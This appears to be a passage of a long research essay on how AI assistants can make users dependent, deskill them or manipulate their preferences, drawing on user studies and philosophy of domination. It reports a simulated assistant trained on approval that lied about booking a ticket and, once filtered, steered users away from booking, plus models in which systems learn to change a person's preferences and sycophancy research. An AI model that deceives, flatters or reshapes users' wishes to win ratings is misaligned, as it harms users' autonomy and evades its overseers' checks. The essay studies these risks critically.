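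Ordinary safety tests mostly missed the change. On standard measures of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant then steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

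No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are. The harms were also plain to any outsider who read the conversations, unlike a gradual loss of practice. The ability to tell users apart could be useful. An apprentice who rated coaching higher might get coaching, while the shop owner got finished letters. But this would help the apprentice only if she liked being coached at the time, not just when looking back years later.

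Later evidence weakens the case that approval is the sole cause. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 showed that thumbs-up ratings could contribute to flattery in a real product, though the flattery was general and not aimed at a few users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model already gives. The result gives no reason to expect an increase when they are not overrepresented.

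*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. On three tests, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The paper found stronger signs that sycophancy originated in the earlier stages, when a model learns from ordinary text and then from examples of good answers.

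These results concern flattery, and unlike Meta's characters, none of the three models had gone through repeated rounds of training on its own users' behaviour. But the results suggest that an assistant could also learn to hand users finished letters before anyone has rated its answers. People who write example answers for a model to imitate presumably respond to a request for a letter by writing the letter. The assistant would then tend to do the work for the user, and a provider would not remove that tendency by dropping approval ratings.

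### Scores that depend on a changed person

Most training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when an assistant can change the preferences by which people judge it. They add a variable, θ, to the standard mathematical model of decision-making to represent the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and the same action can get a different score depending on which value of θ is used to evaluate it.

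One of their examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time, because the original Bob judges it, and +100 each time after that, because the converted Bob does. If each action counts as Bob sees it at the moment, the total over three steps is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Because leaving Bob alone scores less, a system trained over three or more steps will learn to convert him, even though nobody gave it that aim. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If the changed person can be better satisfied, on average, than the original could be, the highest-scoring policy over a long enough period is to change her.

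Choosing a better judge is surprisingly hard. Letting Bob as he ends up judge everything makes the problem worse, because his original objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary preference training resembles this, since raters judge an answer after it has had the chance to persuade them. Letting the original person judge everything also causes problems. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, may at first endorse unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot would keep encouraging them after he might have come to question them. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant that kept serving his original ambition would keep him miserable.

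A more cautious rule would allow only policies that every possible version of the person prefers to having no assistant. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find that each either permits bad influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

The same problem arises with the shop owner if the assistant has changed what she wants from her work, because her ratings reflect only what she wants now.

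A loss of skill can distort a score even if her preferences stay the same. This would happen if the provider scored each letter by how much it improved on what she could have written alone. If her skill stayed at 0.6, ten finished letters would score 4.0 in total. In the numerical model, her skill falls with each letter, so the improvement grows and the total comes to 6.1. About a third of that total would come from her decline. Ten coached letters would score only 0.6, because she would soon need little help.

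### What pushes the other way

A critic might say that the market would discourage companies from making their customers dependent. A company that left its customers helpless would get a bad reputation and lose business to rivals, and it would see its mistake if it measured results over years. Reputation, competition and long-term measurement can each have this effect under the right conditions.

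Reputation works when people can see the harm and know who caused it, as they could with OpenAI's flattering update. But if the shop owner later struggled to write a letter, she might blame her age or workload and feel even more grateful for the assistant.

Measuring success over a longer period helps prevent a harm when that harm eventually lowers the measure. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but later makes people trust and use a site less. A system that optimised for next month's clicks as well as today's would avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Dependency instead increases use, because a dependent customer stays. If the provider measured success by the share of customers who remained after two years, the shop owner would count as a success. The provider's figures would not include any letters she wrote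 after leaving, when she would most need her skill.

A useful long-term measure would have to fall when a user became dependent. It could track, for example, how well she does without the assistant or how many options she still has. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users about regret or progress days or weeks later. They admit that this is difficult, because the answers arrive late, may be sparse or biased, and raise privacy concerns when collected. It is also hard to work out which of many earlier responses caused the outcome. Their proposal covers personal advice, and they think immediate preference is still a reasonable target for coding and many other productivity tasks. Those tasks probably include writing business letters, although the shop owner's dependency began there.

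Competition protects new customers only if they can judge the long-term effects before they commit. They are more likely to compare the first letter each assistant helps them produce, on which the assistant that writes for them scores 1.0 and the coach 0.8. Competition for new customers could therefore encourage help that makes people dependent. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economic research into markets where switching is costly, which found that firms tend to "invest then harvest", treating customers generously at first and profiting from them once they are locked in. Laws that let users take their records and an assistant's memories to a rival would reduce those later profits, but would not restore the skills users had lost.

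The market is more likely to protect skill when the buyer is harmed by its loss and can measure it. A college that bought an assistant for apprentices would see how they did in exams without it, and could choose one that coaches them. Singh and colleagues analyse employers in a similar position. In their model, a firm has reason to keep its staff doing some of the work, even when AI does it better, because they may have to take over if the AI fails. Workers who can change jobs also prefer firms where they will learn more, which gives firms that cannot compete on pay a further reason to preserve skill. But the need for a human fallback weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and employers lose some of the benefit of their workers' skills when those workers leave.

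The shop owner is her own employer, so she has the same reason to stay in practice. But she would first have to notice that she was losing her skill, and the letters she sends are as good as ever.

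## What studies of users have found

A direct test of dependency would follow people like the shop owner for two years and occasionally take the assistant away to see how they managed. Most studies of users are shorter or narrower. Researchers have looked at what people type to an assistant, how lonely or attached they feel, and how well they do a task after the AI is taken away.

### When people hand over their judgement

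Sharma and colleagues used Claude to look for what they call situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer site during one week of December 2025. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower this person by describing the forest as scrubland, by pressing them to put economic needs first when they don't believe those needs should come first, or by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

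Even a prisoner can count as empowered under this definition, because it concerns how well someone sees her circumstances and acts within them, however narrow they are. Pettit's idea of domination is about the circumstances themselves, including who has the power to keep the prisoner locked up.

It is rarely clear from a transcript what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower someone. One Claude model set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of these ratings were within one level of human ratings, though that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

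Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, about 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. In some of the first group, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. These rates are low, but if people had a hundred million conversations a day with an assistant, 0.076% would come to 76,000 a day.

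The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore low partly because people use Claude so much for code.

Some transcripts contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that did not seem to be their own, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it immediately, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

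The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. But approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its moral verdicts. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. This makes sense if people mark an assistant down only for harm they have noticed, and it suggests ratings would be a poor way to detect a slow loss of skill.

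To test whether a preference model trained on such tastes would favour disempowering answers, the researchers had Claude draft 3,600 conversations that invited such answers, for instance by ending with a user asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. They then had Claude write 32 answers to each and let a standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers among its choices hardly changed as the samples grew. So this preference model did not push the assistant towards taking over people's judgement, as the feedback loop described earlier might suggest, but it did not discourage it either. The conversations were artificial, the grading was noisy, and choosing among 32 answers is probably a milder pressure than many rounds of training.

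Almost nothing that happened to the shop owner would appear in these figures. Sharma and colleagues do not treat lost skill as disempowering in itself. In their rating guide, they rate the potential to distort actions as "none" when the assistant helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks, which presumably include letters to suppliers. Her questions about the lease might score higher, because they rate regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate.

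The researchers rated "reliance and dependency" separately, as a factor that might make disempowerment more likely. They found it to be severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. But the rating depends on what people tell the assistant, for instance that they can't get through the day without it. Users who are dependent but content have no reason to mention their dependence, and may not be aware of it.

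### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Transcripts cannot show what a user's life would have been like without the assistant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by paying 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

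About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect that would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The difference was still present two weeks after the experiment ended. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported.

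Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an assistant, which may help explain why loneliness fell. But only 7.7% of the written answers described turning to a person instead of an assistant, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. The researchers' exploratory statistical analysis suggests that more time with others and more satisfying contact explain part of the fall in loneliness.

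This matters for dependency because friends and colleagues are among the alternatives that determine a person's exit cost. If the shop owner stops asking other shopkeepers about wholesalers, she may find it awkward to start again. In the experiment, people seem to have resumed such contacts within two weeks, which suggests that many of their alternatives were unused but still available. Loneliness fell more among those who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but it did not fall more among those who used it for more hours a day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes a larger part of people's routines over the years. Long-standing users may also differ in other ways, since they chose when to sign up.

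Giving up AI did not measurably change participants' mood, broader well-being or reported working hours. The researchers did not measure how much work participants got done. Two weeks after the experiment, when only 442 of the 625 participants were still responding, the fourteen-day group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the fourteen days, and both measures were self-reported rather than tests of ability.

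The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main study, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, although correcting for this gave similar results. About 19% of the fourteen-day participants who finished had broken the rules.

The way people entered the study matters more for the question of dependency. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. The shop owner, who would lose £200 a month by leaving, would have turned that down. The results therefore apply mainly to people who would lose fairly little by stopping, and might have been quite different among people who would lose more.

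Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined emotional dependence in two linked studies in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or seeking support. They focused on a voice feature of ChatGPT, which they expected to encourage emotional use, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of its other users.

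Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs of emotional engagement. A survey of 4,076 users found only small differences between the heaviest users and the rest. Heavy users were slightly more likely to think of ChatGPT as a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

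Averages can hide a small group of users. In the simulated experiment described in the previous section, an assistant learned to treat 2% of users differently from everyone else. The ChatGPT data suggest that a small group of real users has unusual emotional needs, which an assistant could learn to respond to differently during training, but they do not show that this has happened.

In the second study, a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Emotional dependence in this study meant distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Participants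 scored low on it early in the trial, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, might have made them both feel lonelier and chat for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

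The conditions the researchers did assign at random had less obvious effects. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. For a given amount of use, both voices were associated with less dependence than text, although this advantage diminished with heavy use. A provider therefore could not safely assume that keeping a chatbot to impersonal topics and making it sound less human would make it harmless. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their participants also used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

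Participants talked to the chatbot for an average of only about five minutes a day, partly because the researchers had asked them to. A month of short conversations on set topics is a poor approximation of how people come to confide in a chatbot over years.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Skill is easier to test than dependence on a chatbot's company, because researchers can take the AI away and set a task. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, as reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). In four 90-minute sessions, pupils in about fifty classes practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had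 only their books and notes.

The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, a loss that could not be seen in the practice marks. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss.

The trial broadly supports the contrast between an assistant that writes the shop owner's letters and one that coaches her. But in the numerical model, coached letters were worse than finished ones, whereas the pupils with the tutor did better than those with the ordinary chatbot even during practice. This was probably because teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and the pupils' common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the mathematics wrong. The model also assumed that coaching builds skill, but the tutored pupils did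 no better in the exam than pupils without AI, so the hints seem to have prevented harm without teaching anything extra.

Four sessions at a single school cannot settle the matter, especially with a model from 2023. Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, including one in Sierra Leone, one in Tennessee and one by Liu and colleagues at an American university, have had mixed results. This is not surprising, because much depends on what the tutor does and whether a teacher directs its use.

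The Turkish pupils failed to learn something new rather than losing an ability they had. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worries that people who lean on these tools will never build the skills they need to use them well. The shop owner already had the skill, and the closest evidence on cases like hers comes from a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

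Scimex, a science news service, reports that before the centres adopted AI, doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused this, the result is more worrying than the Turkish one, because these doctors still carried out every examination themselves and the AI only pointed out possible growths. Even so, they seem to have got worse at finding them within about three months. Patients would not have complained, since someone whose growth is missed is told that nothing was found.

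But the centres were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, and other things may have changed that winter, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. One reason to suspect this is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the gap is also small enough to be chance. The study also does not show whether the doctors lost an ability or just paid less attention when AI was off, or how quickly they would have recovered without it.

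Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, suggested in comments that Healthcare in Europe published that earlier randomised trials may have made AI look more useful than it is. Those trials had found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without. If the doctors had already grown used to AI, their unaided performance may have been worse than it once was. The same problem arose with the shop owner's letters, because the assistant's measured benefit grew as her own writing declined.

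The doctors' decline came to light because hospitals record how many adenomas they find and somebody compared the figures. Most other people who work with AI, including the shop owner, have no such record.

### Companions, attachment and addiction

People who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, are the most likely to become emotionally dependent, but they are a minority. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys that found about one adult in 25 turns to a chatbot for company, and one in ten for advice or emotional support.

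Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They use "emotional overreliance" to mean turning to an AI for comfort in a way that becomes increasingly intense or compulsive, shuts out other people, or weakens a person's independence. This differs from trusting a system beyond its competence, which is also called overreliance. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and had five people mark where these occurred in the conversations.

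At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories. Observable harm, such as damage to someone's confidence or other relationships, appeared in 10.5%, or about 12 histories. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, and longer histories are more likely to contain at least one. Some of the behaviours, such as repeatedly seeking support, also occur between friends.

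The researchers say these behaviours do not necessarily lead to harm. They think the combination matters, for example when someone who defers to the chatbot is also in distress and has few other people to turn to. Recurring patterns of this kind often appeared alongside harm, but with so few cases it is hard to tell which came first. The sample was also limited, because people could decline to donate their most intense conversations and the researchers left out histories that consisted only of role-play. Among the donors whose files recorded times, half had histories covering only a few hours, which is too short to show a habit developing.

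Estimates of how common dependence is also vary with how researchers define it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence on the researchers' own questionnaire. But in the study of young Americans discussed earlier, people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements in questionnaires of this type. A figure from one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how many people would struggle to stop.

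Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies had not demonstrated the attachment and addiction that researchers often write about. Dolan (2026) describes their review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

The review of 12 studies used strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In psychology, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. The review also did not count frequent use as addiction, since someone may talk to a chatbot every night for reassurance without losing control of the habit. One of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate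 to high support from the chatbot. This is evidence that the students found comfort in the chatbot, and perhaps needed it, but not that they had a disorder.

This correction is useful, but it only describes the evidence so far. The review covered work up to 2025, some of it on robots and older scripted chatbots. Its authors had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they do not present as complete. Other researchers interpret the signs differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief Replika users felt after the company removed erotic role-play to withdrawal from an addiction. The comparison is not very convincing, since people also grieve for friends they were not addicted to.

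Leaving her assistant would cost the shop owner £200 a month, even though she is neither attached nor addicted to it.

### Power that nobody has used

Suppose two providers run identical assistants. One is bound by an enforceable contract not to raise prices sharply or secretly favour a wholesaler, and the other has promised nothing. If neither changes anything for two years, their customers will have the same conversations, lose the same amount of skill and be equally lonely. A researcher comparing the two groups by any of the methods above would find no difference, although on most republican accounts the provider that promised nothing dominates its customers more.

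Sharma and colleagues come close to the issue of domination when they define potential. A doctor, they write, has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls access to medicines and shapes his understanding of his own health. Whether she does so depends on whether she acts in what he sees as his interest. Pettit would say that the patient already has a complaint if nothing checks the doctor's control. But the researchers rated what the user and the assistant wrote to each other, not what Anthropic could do to the user. Anthropic had the same power to alter or withdraw Claude in all 1.5 million conversations, so comparing them could not have revealed that power. The researchers leave what they call structural disempowerment, where AI narrows the actions open to people, to later work.

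Researchers could measure the part of a provider's power over users that comes from dependency. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed payment to recruit people willing to stop using the assistant. By varying the payment, researchers could estimate how much different users would have to be paid to stop, and so how much a provider could take from them before they left. The estimates would be imperfect, because someone who has lost a skill without noticing may ask for too little. Having people go without the assistant for a few weeks and testing their work would help correct for this.

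The rest of the provider's power depends on its contract and on who could stop it from changing the assistant. Asking users would not be enough to establish this. The shop owner might truthfully say in a survey that she had never thought of holding back criticism of the provider for fear of losing her account. But the result of Pettit's eyeball test depends on whether she has good reason to be afraid, even if she feels no fear.

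## Whether the machine, its provider or the wider arrangement dominates

If the shop owner is dominated, someone or something must dominate her. The candidates are the machine that writes her letters and advises her, the company that runs it, and the wider arrangement of market and law, which gives the company part of its power over her by letting it write its own terms. Philosophers have accused all three of domination. On Pettit's account, a dominator needs a will, a capacity to interfere in someone's choices, and no effective check on that capacity. Each candidate meets some of these conditions, but not the same ones.

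### A superintelligence that wishes us well

The boldest claim that the machine itself dominates people concerns a superintelligence, a system that would far surpass people at almost everything. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Researchers who take this possibility seriously have mostly asked how to make such a system friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree, because we would have only the freedom it allowed us, like the pets of a kind owner.

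Sparrow considers several ways a friendly machine might avoid being a master. It might interfere only for our good, but then it would be a benevolent dictator. It might ask us what we want and carry out our decision, as civil servants carry out the will of a parliament. Sparrow thinks this meets only half of the republican requirement that power be "hostage to reason". A ruler must listen to reasons, and must also lose power if the people reject the reasons it gives. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but people who worry about superintelligence assume that it could outwit any attempt to restrain it.

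Designers might instead give the machine a lasting wish to serve us. Sparrow replies that if the machine could harm us whenever it wanted to, only its wishes would protect us. We would be free only if its design made it unable to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would still count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also lock in its idea of our interests, which might be wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

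The doubt about agency weakens Sparrow's argument. If built-in limits would stop the machine from being an agent, then on Pettit's account it could not dominate anyone, as its designers intended. Any remaining power would belong to the people who chose the limits.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of premises, roughly as follows.

1. People should want to be free.
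2. Freedom is the absence of domination, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist.

Luck tests premise 3 by putting God in the machine's place. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as a being who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly free, and who is therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply, since God's goodness gives people no control over God, and nobody could overthrow God or is God's equal. God is also incapable of wanting to do wrong, yet philosophers do not usually conclude that God is not an agent. Luck adds that most of us could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore also hope that God does not exist, so those who hope otherwise must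 reject one of its premises.

Luck rejects premise 1, at least as it stands. He imagines a future in which technology has made people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. They go ahead if their superintelligence can never act against their interests, but a superintelligence that can do so stops them. The future without the attack is better, although the machine dominates the people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something can still stop us when stopping us is right.

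Luck finds some support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument about family life. She argues that parents could not give children the care and intimacy they need without some unchecked power over them, though parents should keep that power as small as they can. Luck does not say that adults relate to a superintelligence as children do to parents, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

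The parallel with God relies on a being that is good by definition, so there is no chance that it will misuse its power. Kramer's harmless recluse makes a similar point on a smaller scale. Both examples suggest that a complaint about power is slight when misuse is ruled out. Neither shows that the complaint is slight when it concerns a machine or company whose future conduct is uncertain.

In Luck's story of the aliens, everyone who shares control wants the atrocity, so a machine under their control would let it happen. The story therefore withstands the republican reply that the law already stops individuals from committing atrocities, and does not dominate them if they share control of it. It shows that control by the governed can sometimes allow too much harm. But it concerns the protection of third parties, and gives no reason to accept unchecked power over how a woman runs her own shop.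 The case of parents gives no such reason either. Gheaus excuses their power because children would lose something important without it, and good parents give up that power as the child grows more capable. The shop owner has become less capable, and her letters would be just as good if a contract bound the provider.

Sparrow and Luck disagree less than one would expect from the titles of their papers. Both think that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should agree to be its pets. They differ over how much the lost freedom matters. Luck says that the loss would not be what made such a future bad, provided the right kind of agent was in charge. This goes too far, because losing our freedom would still be bad even if it were worth accepting.

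### Overseers who cannot judge

Sparrow assumes that nobody could restrain a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would follow if people kept a legal right to do so. Rost considers a superintelligent system with authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate.

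Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. Oversight of central banks depends on this equality. A bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them. One check can make up for the weakness of another because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge whether the bank is doing its job. If they could not, all the checks would weaken together. Legislators could not follow the published reasoning, assess the answers to their questions or know when to dismiss anyone, so they would have little practical ability to use their right to override the system.

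This problem differs from secrecy because disclosure would not help if a system's reasoning were beyond human understanding. Some American courts have used a risk-scoring program called COMPAS in sentencing, and its developer kept the method secret for commercial reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not compel disclosure and instead required warnings to judges about the program's limits. The method was a simple statistical one, so people could have followed it if they had seen it. Rost thinks existing republican theory does not explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of a system that people cannot understand, and that better institutions alone would not solve the problem.

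Rost is a little too pessimistic about vetoes. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can still refuse an operation, and her refusal is a real check if the surgeon has to stop, but she lacks a good way of deciding when to refuse. Similarly, a veto would limit what a superintelligence could do to people, provided it couldn't get round the veto, but people would sometimes block good decisions and let bad ones through.

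Something like this has already happened in the shop, even though the assistant is not a superintelligence. The owner can reject its advice, but she no longer compares wholesalers herself, so she would be guessing. Rost also describes how a limited mandate can grow. Legislators see the system do well in one area, so they vote, through the proper process, to give it another, and then another, until little is left for them to decide. In much the same way, the shop owner extended the assistant's role from letters to wholesalers to the lease, each time for sensible reasons.

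### Whether today's assistants can dominate

The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think that algorithms cannot dominate anyone, because they have no will or intentions. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports their view that automated decisions might even reduce domination, since a program has no moods and leaves officials less room for discretion. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, or the algorithm may simply carry out the will of the people who made it.

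A current assistant is harder to classify than a lending formula because it can plan, work through long tasks and choose methods that nobody specified. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant trained on simulated approval learned to talk users out of a trip when it could not book their ticket. This looks like misrepresenting someone's options, and nobody had told the assistant to do it. But Pettit also requires that a dominator know it has the power to interfere, and the small model in that experiment probably did not know this.

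A provider's power to retrain an assistant or switch it off does not by itself prevent the assistant from dominating its users. A plantation owner can dismiss his overseer at any time, but the overseer still dominates the slaves if the owner does not care how he treats them. Such a power protects people only if it is used on their behalf. So if assistants came to have lasting aims of their own, both the assistant and the provider might dominate the shop owner. For now, the best reason to think that the assistant does not dominate anyone is that it probably has no will in the sense that Pettit's account requires.

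This means some interference has no culprit. If training made the assistant favour one wholesaler and nobody at the company noticed, the shop owner's complaint would be about a faulty product. The complaint would be about domination once the company discovered the bias and could decide for itself whether to keep it.

### The provider's power to revise a relationship

A company can make decisions through its managers, so it has a will in the relevant sense. It can also intervene in a user's conversations without taking part in them. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that this gives providers of AI companions a kind of power that nobody has over an ordinary friendship.

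The provider is a third party to a user's conversation with an AI companion. It decides how the companion responds, can change those responses without the companion's consent or resistance, and can shut the companion down. Parents who employ a nanny have much less control over her. They can set her hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else.

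Lange uses "unilateral relationship revision power" to mean a provider's ability to change how an AI system behaves towards a user from outside their conversation, where the user cannot hold the provider to account. Lange compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly writes the words that Christian speaks to Roxane. Learning the truth would not have solved Roxane's problem, because Christian had not written the words she might complain about, and Cyrano was not the man she was talking to.

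Having this power is not wrong in itself, since novelists have it over characters readers love. Lange objects to designing a product that invites the expectations people have of a friend while keeping a power that makes those expectations impossible to meet. He considers this a serious reason against such designs, though other reasons could outweigh it.

Lange draws out three implications. The first, "normative hollowing", is that a companion's expressions of care bind nobody. A friend who learns of your divorce and promises to keep in touch has taken on an obligation, while a companion can make the same promise and lose its caring manner in the next update. The second, "displaced vulnerability", is that a user confides in the companion, but the company decides how her disclosures are treated. The third, "structural irreconcilability", is that after a painful change, nobody in the conversation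 with the companion can apologise and do better, as a friend who hurt you could. Even if the company reverses the change, it is only making another product decision.

### What happened when companions changed

Researchers have studied two changes of this kind. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new model, GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, comparing the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among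 posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These posts show that a provider's decision can hurt people who had no complaint about their conversations. They don't show how common such hurt is, because people who post on these forums are probably keener than most users, and a post can't establish a diagnosis. OpenAI had announced its change in advance and Replika had not, which might explain part of the difference between the two cases. Replika also sells itself as a companion, so its users had more to lose.

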